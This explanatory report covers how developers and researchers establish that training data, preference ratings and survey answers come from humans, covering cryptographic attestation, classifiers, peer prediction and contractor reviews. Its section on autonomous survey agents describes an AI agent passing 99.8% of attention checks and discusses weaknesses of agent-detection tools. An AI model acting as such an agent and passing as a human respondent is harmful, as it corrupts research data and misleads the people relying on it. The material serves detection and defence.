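# Proving that training data and feedback come from humans

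## What human origin means and where human data enters AI training

Data has human origin if a person, not an AI model, produced it. AI developers rely on human origin when they collect text from the web, pay people to write example answers, or hire raters to compare chatbot answers. A language model can now do much of this writing and rating in seconds, and the result often looks the same as a person's. Several organisations have therefore built attestation schemes. An attestation is a statement about a person or a piece of data, usually signed cryptographically so that others can check who made the statement.

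One item of such data shows what the claim involves. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. A rater reads a user's request and two answers from two different models, then picks a grade between −3 (the first answer is much better) and 3 (the second is much better), with no zero on the scale. The rater adds a sentence or two of explanation. Three to five people graded each item, and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. Suppose one of them entered −2. For that −2 to count as human, four things have to be true, and in practice they come apart:

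- Presence: a person was at the keyboard, and not a program running the account.
- Distinctness: that person is not also one of the other raters under another name.
- Unaided work: the person formed the judgment (or, for written data, the text) without taking it from a model.
- Integrity: nobody has altered the data since the rater entered it.

The dataset relies heavily on distinctness, even for a single grade. Wang and colleagues keep the three grades that agree most with each other, discard the item if those three lie more than two points apart, and otherwise average them. If one person held three of the five accounts and entered −2 from each, the filter would keep those grades and drop those of two honest raters who disagreed. The same would happen if three strangers had each copied the same chatbot's verdict. The published grade is a rounded average, so it can differ from what any one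 rater entered. That doesn't violate integrity, because the rule for computing it is public, but an undisclosed change would.

Each known scheme supports only some of these claims. Personhood credentials, which prove that the holder is a distinct person without revealing who, and World ID, which relies on an iris scan, provide evidence of presence and distinctness. Records of the writing process provide evidence of unaided work. C2PA content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file, mainly provide evidence of integrity.

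### Where human data enters training

Training starts with a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, mostly from the web, from which the model learns to predict the next word. Lambert (2025) illustrates the result in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. The people who wrote the web pages in a corpus were mostly writing for other people, not to train a model, and they provided no attestation of human authorship. Developers assume long afterwards that humans wrote this kind of data.

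The further training uses data from people the developer pays. Some write good answers to sample requests, called demonstrations, which the model learns to imitate. Others do crowdwork, which consists of small online tasks such as labelling, summarising or answering surveys, through platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their labels serve as training data for classifiers and as the answer key when researchers test models, so a false label can distort the test results as well as the model.

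Preference data, judgments of which of several answers is better, can come from the same platforms. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar different models' answers are, used 31,250 ratings and pairwise choices from raters recruited on Prolific. Raters had to have English as their first language, but this requirement doesn't show how they arrived at each choice. Developers can do without raters when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Human preferences matter most where no such check exists, such as in judging whether a story is engaging, and false judgments are also hardest to spot there.

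A grade of −2 is not yet something a chatbot can learn from. The usual intermediate step is a reward model, a network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the standard version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

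Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. If the network scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, it predicts a 73% chance that the rater picks A. If the rater did pick A, the loss is 0.31 and the scores need only a small correction. If the rater picked B, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is about 2.7 times as large and in the opposite direction. The calculation is the same whether a person or a program made the choice.

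Once the reward model is trained, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A modest amount of data can produce a large improvement. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the English part of their dataset, at most about 32,000 graded pairs, and used that reward model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct further. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

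### Synthetic data on purpose

Much training data is openly machine-generated. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted and revised the requests, wrote the answers, and then rewrote each answer to fit the company's written statement of how Claude should behave. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this material improved behaviour on a test of misconduct as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test. Most of the improvement depended on the final rewrite, without which the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. Synthetic data also goes into pretraining. The corpus for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) combines natural text, "semi-synthetic" data such as web pages that a model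 has augmented, and tasks and solutions generated from scratch.

Cost is a large part of the reason. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human preference judgment costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one, including the conversation it refers to, costs one to two cents. They trained three small open models on the human or synthetic data that each budget would buy. Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Human data on helpfulness caught up only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. Human data on summarisation never caught up. A language model judged these comparisons and may have favoured synthetic data, although on a small sample it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

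The concern is synthetic data that a developer believes came from humans, since a developer who knowingly makes such data is not misled. The price gap that draws developers to synthetic data also tempts raters, who can collect a human's fee for a judgment that costs a cent or less to generate. Whether such labels make the trained model worse is empirically disputed, and so is model collapse, the degradation of models trained over successive generations on the output of earlier ones. But the labels can cause a buyer other problems even if the model's quality holds up. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict the commercial use of preference data labelled by its GPT-4 model, and that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers. A developer who unknowingly bought GPT-4's judgments as human ones could face both problems without having been able to plan for them.

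### Attestation and detection

There are two broad ways to find out whether data came from humans. Detection uses software to look for statistical traces that models leave in the data. In attestation, somebody checks the person or device when the data is produced, or earlier, and vouches for them. Anyone who later uses the data must decide whether to trust the party that vouched.

A single grade gives a detector little to work with, since a choice among six grades carries at most 2.6 bits of information. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, built a detector that combines the grade with features of the answers, such as length and complexity, because these features affect models' grades and people's grades differently. They tested it on several datasets, including HelpSteer3, and measured F1, which combines false alarms and misses; 100% is perfect, and their near-random baselines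 scored around 50%. On HelpSteer3, the detector scored 63.9% from a single judgment and 85.0% from a batch of 16 by the same kind of judge. Merging the scale into "better" and "worse" cut the score from 72.9% to 57.7%. Detection is therefore of some use against a rater who has a chatbot grade a whole batch, but of little use against one who uses a chatbot only occasionally. It will probably become less effective over time, since the models that people like best were the hardest to detect.

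On some tasks, machine answers are even harder to detect. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one person at a time in a group of 19 film raters with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the group scored 0.199 both with and without the model, and the two scores passed a statistical test of equivalence (p = 0.004). The model did not pass when the task was judging the truth of political statements (p = 0.155). The film raters agreed so little that a new rater could differ from them without standing out, which makes the film result less impressive. But a lot of preference data also concerns matters of taste.

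Improvements in models' writing and judgment do not weaken attestation in the same way. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) base their case on the claim that AI systems cannot pass as people offline or forge advanced cryptography. Attestation can still fail if the issuer, the body that grants the credential, makes mistakes or cheats, or if a verified person sells or lends an account. Verifying a person also does not show that they produced the judgment they submit.

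### Hashes, signatures, certificates and zero-knowledge proofs

Most of the schemes rest on four cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a platform publishes the hash of a batch of grades on Monday, anyone who receives the batch on Friday can recompute the hash, and a match shows that the batch has not changed since Monday.

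That helps only if the published hash is genuine, which a digital signature can establish. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone can check the result with the public key. Producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible, so a valid signature shows that somebody with access to the key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show who signed it or whether the contents are true.

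An issuer connects a public key to a person or thing by signing a certificate, which states that the key belongs to, for example, a certain company, a certain model of camera, or a person whose passport the issuer has examined. Web browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the right site. The reader still has to trust the issuer, but no longer has to trust thousands of strangers.

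A certificate that carries a name does not suit people who want to stay anonymous, but a zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a well-known illustration, Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ in colour. Ben hides both behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is which colour.

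The holder of a personhood credential can prove that a recognised issuer signed it without showing the credential itself. The service receives only a per-service pseudonym, a code that is always the same for that person at that service. A second account under the same credential would produce the same code, so the service can refuse it. In the design Adler and colleagues call for, services cannot tell which of their codes belong to the same person, even if they pool their records with the issuer's.

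### Borderline cases

Even if all of these tools work perfectly, they leave open what "unaided" means. Wang and colleagues' guidelines for raters require explanations free of spelling and grammar mistakes, allow a search engine for checking facts, and forbid copying from AI tools. A rater who fixes a typo with a spellchecker has still decided on the −2 alone. It is less clear whether the rater is unaided when the same program offers to rewrite the whole sentence. Search engines also now often put a model-written answer above the links, so a rater can break the rule on AI tools while following the rule on search.

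Whether data produced with a translation tool counts as human depends on what the developer needs from the rater. Raters for the multilingual part of the dataset had to be fluent in the language concerned but explain their choices in English. If a Korean rater writes the explanation in Korean and has software translate it, the judgment is human but the software has chosen the English wording. The result is human data for a reward model that learns only from the grades, but much less so for a model that learns to imitate the explanations. If the rater instead uses the software to read the two Korean answers, the grade reflects the quality of the translations, and the rater may not notice clumsy Korean in one of the originals.

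A person who edits a model's draft satisfies presence, distinctness and integrity, but only partly satisfies unaided work, and no standard unit measures how much. The person might change three words, or keep the opening line and discard the argument. The semi-synthetic web pages in the Alice AI corpus are a similar mixture, though in that case the person wrote first and the model revised. A developer who wants demonstrations for their correctness might accept an edited draft if the writer disclosed it, but one who wants them for the way people write probably would not.

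The hardest case, which also leaves the least trace, is a rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot, reads the verdict and enters −2. A person was there, no one else was using that person's name, and a signature on the record would verify, but the chatbot made the choice, and preference data consists of those choices. In milder cases, for example, a rater leans towards −1, consults the chatbot and settles on −2, and might not be able to say whose judgment it was. Wang and colleagues report that both companies that supplied their raters took measures to keep language models out of the work. Beyond those measures, the claim that the grades are unaided depends on the raters having followed the rule.

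## Crowdworkers and survey takers who use language models

Some paid workers use chatbots even when a task forbids it, and many tasks don't forbid it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much crowdwork was done with chatbots, in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk one dollar per summary to condense abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to about 100 words. They borrowed the task from a 2019 experiment on how information gets lost as people retell it, which depended on people doing the retelling themselves.

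Off-the-shelf detectors did badly on these texts. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries the researchers had made with ChatGPT. So they trained a classifier for this task, mainly on 128 summaries workers had written for the 2019 experiment and 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. It correctly classified 99% of the summaries held back from training.

The classifier gives each summary a probability of being machine-written. With a cut-off of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) count as synthetic, and with a cut-off of 98%, 15 (33%) do. The headline range of 33 to 46% therefore reflects only the choice of cut-off. It leaves out sampling error, which is large with 46 summaries. The two 95% confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%. Five workers typed their whole summary without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. That is reassuring,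 but five is very few, and the study covers one task that is easy to do with a chatbot, in one month of 2023.

### The experiments on Prolific

In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro (2025) repeated the task with more people on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers. Although the paper was published in 2025, the first of its two experiments took place only four to six weeks after the Mechanical Turk study. They gave 161 workers no instructions about language models and estimated the share of machine-written summaries in three ways, which gave 33.3%, 35.2% and 35.4%. Of the workers, 53% had pasted text. The classifier, which had no access to that information, flagged 55% of the summaries with pasted text and 9% of the others.

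Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", as Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) note in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. An identity check is evidence that a real person is present and that each account belongs to a different person. Both could be true of all 161 workers even if a chatbot wrote a third of the summaries.

The second experiment tested whether researchers can prevent workers from using language models. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro randomly assigned 720 workers to nine conditions, which combined three versions of the instructions with three ways of presenting the abstract. The instructions either didn't mention language models, asked workers indirectly to use their own words, or asked them directly not to use a model. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as text with copying and pasting disabled, or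 as an image, which workers couldn't copy as text. Estimated use was 27.6% with no request and ordinary text, and 15.9% with a direct request and an image. The indirect request reduced use by only about two percentage points (p = 0.38), while the direct request, disabling copying and pasting, and using an image each had a statistically significant effect.

The summaries that the classifier flagged were much more alike than the rest, scoring 45.6% against 27.1% on a measure of similarity. They also kept more of the key terms from the abstract, 40.1% against 31.2%, and in the 2019 experiment people's ratings of quality had correlated closely with that measure. A buyer who checks summaries one at a time would therefore tend to prefer the machine-aided ones, and would notice the sameness only by reading many together. For a developer who wants example answers in many human styles, the sameness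 is the more serious defect. A drawback of the direct request was that workers who received it kept fewer key terms, perhaps because they became wary of reusing the abstract's wording.

Afterwards the researchers asked all 720 workers whether they had used ChatGPT for the task. They had identified 31 users from clear signs, such as an implausibly short completion time or stray text from the ChatGPT web page, but only 11 of these admitted it. Of the other 689 workers, 31 admitted use. Asking alone would have found 42 users, or 6%, far below the classifier's estimates. Hurdles can make the remaining use harder to detect, since a page that blocks pasting also removes pasting as a clue. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro also suspect that strict rules make workers less willing to admit use.

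### Estimating prevalence with an imperfect classifier

A classifier misses some machine-written texts and flags some human ones, so the share it flags isn't the share that machines wrote. If the error rates are known, simple algebra corrects for them. Call the true share of machine-written texts π, the true-positive rate (the share of machine-written texts that the classifier flags) *t*, and the false-positive rate (the share of human texts that it flags) *f*. The flagged share *q* then mixes correct flags with false ones, and solving for π gives the estimate:

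$$q = \pi t + (1-\pi) f \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose 350 of 1,000 summaries are machine-written and the classifier has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It flags 315 machine-written summaries and 13 human ones, 328 in all. A researcher who knows only the number of flags and the two rates can calculate the true share as (32.8% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 35%. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro made this correction with the error rates from their training data, and their estimate rose from 33.3% to 35.4%.

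Their remaining estimate, 35.2%, is the average of the classifier's probabilities, with no cut-off. Before averaging, they calibrated the classifier, adjusting its probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the texts it rates at 70% are machine-written. If three texts have probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10%, a 50% cut-off counts two of the three (67%) as synthetic, whereas the average is 53%.

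The three figures all come from the same classifier, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The correction is also accurate only if the error rates from the training data hold for the new texts. The classifier was trained to recognise unedited text from OpenAI's models, so it may miss more text from workers who edit the output or use another company's model. If the true-positive rate in the example were 60%, the same 328 flags would mean that 53% of the summaries were machine-written.

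When few texts are machine-written, the false-positive rate matters more. If the classifier flags 10 of 1,000 texts and its false-positive rate is 2%, the formula gives a machine-written share of about −1%, which is impossible. Either the false-positive rate was lower on these texts than the researcher assumed, or chance kept the number of flags down. In both cases, the flags are no evidence that any text was machine-written. The same problem arises with AI agents, discussed below.

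### What workers and researchers report

Workers may be more open about using language models in general than about using one for the task they have just submitted. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed participants on a research platform, and 34% said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that the platform was Prolific and that the researchers promised about 800 participants that admitting this would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About a quarter said they used models sometimes, and fewer than a tenth said they used them very often.

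The 34% is close to the estimates from the summarising experiments, but it is the share of people who have ever used a model on a survey, not the share of answers that a model wrote. Most of these people used one only sometimes, so the share of affected answers is probably much lower. Their most common reason was wanting help to express a thought, which is closer to the borderline cases of unaided work than to handing the task to a model.

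Zhang, Xu and Alvero also compared model-written answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. Zulkey reports that the human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. Researchers need such examples to train classifiers to recognise hostile language and to measure hostility in surveys.

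Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 38 had done so to train machine-learning models and 58 to evaluate models' output. Forty-four of the 100 had seen answers they took to be model-written. The rate was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed such answers.

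Most of the 44 had seen it coming. Forty-one had expected model use before they collected the data, and 31 of those had taken precautions, usually a warning (21) or attention checks (19), which are questions that test whether a respondent is reading. Only ten had disabled pasting, although in the Prolific experiments that had a measurable effect. The clues they relied on were mostly matters of judgment: 28 mentioned a typical AI style and 28 an unusually fast completion. Only nine had a worker tell them outright. Their responses varied widely, and many took more than one of these steps:

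| What the researcher did | Number of the 44 |
|---|---|
| Excluded the answers | 25 |
| Kept them with a label | 12 |
| Set them aside for separate analysis | 11 |
| Kept them without special treatment | 6 |
| Rejected the worker's submission | 17 |
| Blocked the worker | 17 |
| Withheld payment | 7 |
| Took no action against the worker | 13 |

People who worry about the problem were probably more likely to answer, and 44% is the share of researchers who ever noticed model use, not the share of their data affected. The penalties may be the more troubling result. If a third of researchers reject work because it reads like a chatbot's, some of them have surely rejected honest people who write formally. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire, which did not forbid it.

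### Autonomous agents in surveys

In all of these cases a person was at the keyboard, at least to paste the answer, but an AI agent can open a survey and complete it with no person there. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built such an agent, which passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Survey companies designed these checks to catch inattentive people. Humans did worse than the agent, passing 86% in a test at Prolific that Gordon (2026) describes in *Authenticity checks*.

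The paper won a prize from *PNAS*, the journal that published it. In Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), Westwood argues that the technology to verify human participation already exists and that only the will to use it is missing, which amounts to a call for attestation. How urgent this is depends on how many agents are taking surveys, and Westwood acknowledges in the paper that nobody has a precise measure.

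An exchange in *PNAS* followed. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, took the question from surveys to behavioural experiments. Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied that evidence shows the contamination of surveys to be "real and substantial". Three days after the letter's publication date, five other researchers submitted a response, which the journal rejected in May and which they then published themselves. In this *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that the debate runs three things together:

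- Assistance: a human respondent uses a model for some answers, typically the open-ended ones.
- Simple completion: a person gives an agent a link, and the agent fills in that survey.
- Embedded agents: agents live on a survey platform as members, find surveys and complete them with no human involved.

They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey. An embedded agent would also have to build up a credible account history and get past the platform's checks on devices and behaviour. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey platform CloudResearch, compares Westwood's test to robbing a piggy bank rather than a bank vault.

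The distinction is useful, but it protects buyers less than Rothschild and colleagues imply. A verified worker with years of honest history could give survey links to an agent. That would count as simple completion, and the worker would still pass checks on identity and account history because both would be genuine. Only checks made during the survey could catch the agent.

Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code, and that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire, sampling procedure or analysis. Rothschild and colleagues see no sign that the usual countermeasures were applied first, so they suspect that the rate of assistance reported in the reply is inflated. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the evidence for the alarm, and the main evidence against it has a similar weakness.

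### How many agents are there?

For the preprint *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected 5,200 responses in 13 samples from ten platforms and ran an automated check for signs that software, not a person, was operating the browser. The check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the samples and about 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, which counts the 13 samples as 13 companies.

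The flagged responses were also poor, with low consistency and comprehension. When Gordon and colleagues gave real chatbots the same survey, they scored better than humans on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues conclude that most of what they caught was old-fashioned scripted bots, and that differences between platforms in the quality of human respondents matter several times more than agents do.

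Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Two of the authors, including Gordon, work at the company, and a third used to advise it. The others told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't given external researchers access to the tool.

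Prolific has a commercial interest in the results. In an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research*, its chief executive Phelim Bradley (2026) used them to argue that platforms which recruit their own participants, as Prolific does, supply a good respondent for $8.26, compared with $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels. That interest alone does not make the findings wrong. Gordon and Rothschild, a past adviser to Prolific, also co-authored the experiments that found a third of the summaries on Prolific to be machine-written, a result unlikely to have helped its sales.

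The closed tool is the more serious problem, because the published test of its accuracy supports less than it seems to. According to Retraction Watch, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and wrongly flagged none of 124 that humans had completed. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of 124 correct results in a row is (1 − *f*)¹²⁴. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

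$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/124} \approx 2.4\%$$

A tool that wrongly flags one person in 42 would thus still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. At that rate, 4,800 human respondents would produce about 115 false flags. The tool flagged fewer than 48 in the samples from outside Mechanical Turk, so its real false-positive rate there must have been below 2.4%, but the test does not rule out that all of those flags were false. False flags would change the Mechanical Turk result less. With a false-positive rate of 2.4% and perfect detection, 16% flagged still implies (16 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or about 14%, automated responses. This assumes that the tool is as accurate on ordinary Mechanical Turk workers as on the people in the test, whom Prolific had picked for their very high approval ratings.

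False alarms, though, can only inflate the count of agents. The claim that agents are rare depends on the tool's true-positive rate, which was tested even less well. The 125 agent surveys came from five agents that each took the survey 25 times. Four were commercial products, and Prolific had built the fifth to avoid detection. These results are weak evidence of how well the tool would catch an agent with a different design. If it caught only a tenth of the agents now in use, a 1% flag rate would mean that 10% of responses came from agents. The poor quality of the flagged responses suggests that the tool found few or no chatbot-driven agents on these platforms, either because there were few or none to find or because the tool missed them.

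Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), is less reassuring. The researchers developed tests that separated verified humans from three AI agents, then used them on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants on each platform failed, compared with 2.4% of humans tested in person. (This 2.4% is a measured rate and matches the bound above by coincidence.) The Association for Psychological Science reports failure rates of 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. After correcting for false positives, and assuming that the tests catch every agent, the estimated shares of participants who are agents are about 4%, 8% and 39%.

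Both preprints find Mechanical Turk far worse than the other platforms, but they differ widely on how bad it is and on whether the others have a noticeable problem. Part of this difference may come from the comparison group, because people who take a test in person, with a researcher nearby, probably pay more attention than people rushing through surveys at home. If careless humans fail the tests more than 2.4% of the time, the corrected figures are too high.

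A blind trial would help settle this. DeLuca (2026) presented a plan for one at a market-research conference in April. Competing teams would submit agents and detection tools, judges at MIT would keep the record of which responses were human, and each test would include 500 verified humans. A tool that flagged none of the 500 would have a false-positive rate of at most about 0.6%, at the same confidence level.

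### Real people who look like bots

Litman's own research shows how easily the counts can mislead. Between 2018 and 2023, Litman and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of bad data, which other researchers had taken for bots. They showed these respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as "eggplant" and "brinjal", and 96% chose the Indian name. The team then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and found people who filled in surveys for the money, many of them outside the United States and with little English. These respondents would have passed a check that tested only whether a human was present. The team also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale.

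Tougher screening removes more bogus respondents, but different screens give different results about who is genuine. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* describes three screens that Pew applied to the same 11,114 respondents, who had joined an online survey in November 2024 as adults living in the United States. Of these, 9,151 passed the trap questions and 5,745 passed CloudResearch's automated system. Pew could match only 3,977, or 36%, to a voter file record. Voter matching comes closest to an identity check, but it also excludes real people, such as those who have never registered to vote.

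### Peer prediction

Preference data gives a buyer fewer clues about language model use than a survey with open-ended questions, because a choice between two answers leaves no prose to inspect. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose judging raters by the information in their answers, which requires neither correct answers for comparison nor proof of identity. They build on peer prediction, a family of methods that score each person by how well their answers predict other people's.

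Counting agreement alone does not work, because if 95% of comments in a dataset are harmless, someone who always answers "harmless" will agree with other raters on nearly every comment. To correct for this, an established method gives a rater credit for agreeing with a peer about the same question and subtracts credit when the rater's answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different one. Someone who always gives the same answer loses as much credit as they gain and ends near zero.

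Raters who copy the same chatbot defeat this version, because they agree with each other on specific questions. Suppose GPT-4 picks A in half of a set of comparisons and B in the other half. Two raters who copy it agree on every question, and their answers to different questions match half the time, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Honest raters who agree on 80% of questions score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues have the buyer put the questions to a model too. They then compare raters only within groups of questions to which the buyer's model gave the same answer. For a choice between two options, with *Z* standing for the model's answer, the score is:

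$$S = \sum_{z} P(Z=z)\,\big[P(\text{match, same question} \mid z) - P(\text{match, different questions} \mid z)\big]$$

Among the comparisons in which GPT-4 chose A, two honest raters might both choose A in 50%, both choose B in 30%, and split in the other 20%. They then match on 80% of questions. Each chooses A 60% of the time, so across different questions they match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and the score is the difference, 0.28. A rater who copies GPT-4 enters A every time. An honest peer matches the copier 60% of the time whether the question is the same or different, so the score is zero. Two copiers match 100% of the time in both cases and also score zero. The method rewards raters who depart from the model's answer on the same questions as their peers.

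In practice, a chatbot may answer the same question differently when two people ask it, so the buyer's copy does not remove all the correlation between copiers. The paper's strongest guarantee, which covers every way of cheating, requires that almost none remains. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this requirement with five models and found that it generally fails. A weaker condition requires that people's answers remain more closely related to each other than a model's answers are to a person's or to another copy's. This generally held when the buyer used the same model as the cheaters. The weaker condition protects against raters who copy a model or answer at random, on some or all of their questions, but not against someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's, like the rater who moves from −1 to −2 after consulting a chatbot.

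The researchers tested the method on real datasets, replacing some of the raters with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scores above a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, the new method averaged 0.85, and the best of four alternatives averaged 0.70. When the mix of cheaters was unfavourable, at the tenth percentile of the trials, the new method scored 0.77 and the alternatives scored 0.45 or less. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments, the new method beat the best alternative by only 0.01 or 0.02.

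An accuracy of 0.85 is enough to decide whose work to recheck, but hardly enough to justify withholding someone's pay. Some original raters scored below the average cheater, either because their questions were difficult or because they were already cheating, since nobody knows who was honest in the original data. The preference data also suited the method because it had four raters per comparison and about 180 comparisons per rater. On matters of pure taste, such as the film ratings in the study by He, Leng and colleagues, people agree so little that there is not much shared information to reward.

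Peer prediction also cannot replace proof that raters are distinct. It treats agreement that the model's answer doesn't explain as a sign that two people each thought about the question, so one person who entered the same opinions from several accounts would score well on all of them.

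## Paid AI trainers who use AI or share their accounts

AI developers buy much of their training data through companies that vet people more thoroughly than a research platform does. Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI recruit contractors, advertise the contractors' qualifications and sell their work to developers. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 such workers. One Mercor recruit had an on-camera interview with an AI, and her contract required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

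Trainers do more than choose between two answers. Some write rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what a good answer contains. Others write the ideal answer, or a reasoning trace that records every step towards it for a model to imitate. The data companies sell human expertise, and all of them forbid trainers to use AI.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

On one OpenAI project, hundreds of contractors read real people's conversations with ChatGPT. *Inside 'Project Lily'*, by Cox (2026) of the news site 404 Media, describes how a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several answers. Work for OpenAI can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Cox's follow-up, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), reports that employers have dismissed some of them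 for using AI. The number isn't public, but one contractor spoke of "tons" caught "in a group of thousands", which could mean 1% or 20%.

The account is based on internal documents and on three contractors who spoke anonymously. Two of them said employers had dismissed people for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company's contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it removes experts immediately once it confirms they have used one. The spokesperson did not explain how Mercor confirms this. OpenAI declined to comment, according to a digest of the article published under the same title on the technology news site Slashdot (2026).

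Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots (too many em dashes, for example) and very fast completion. They must weigh the overall pattern rather than rely on a single clue. They may not run the text through GPTZero or any other detector, because their instructions describe such tools as unreliable, which fits GPTZero's poor results in the Mechanical Turk study. Reviewers may not use AI in their own reviews either, and for them the ban covers Grammarly and AI translation, two of the borderline cases of unaided work. They also may not tell a suspect what raised the suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

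The distrust of detectors is reasonable, but a reviewer who looks for em dashes relies on much the same traces as the software. The public documents contain no error rate for reviewers. Contractors post examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether AI wrote them. "Usually the answer is yes," one told Cox, but that is only the opinion of other contractors. Apart from speed, all the clues are in the written critiques, not in the ratings used to train a reward model.

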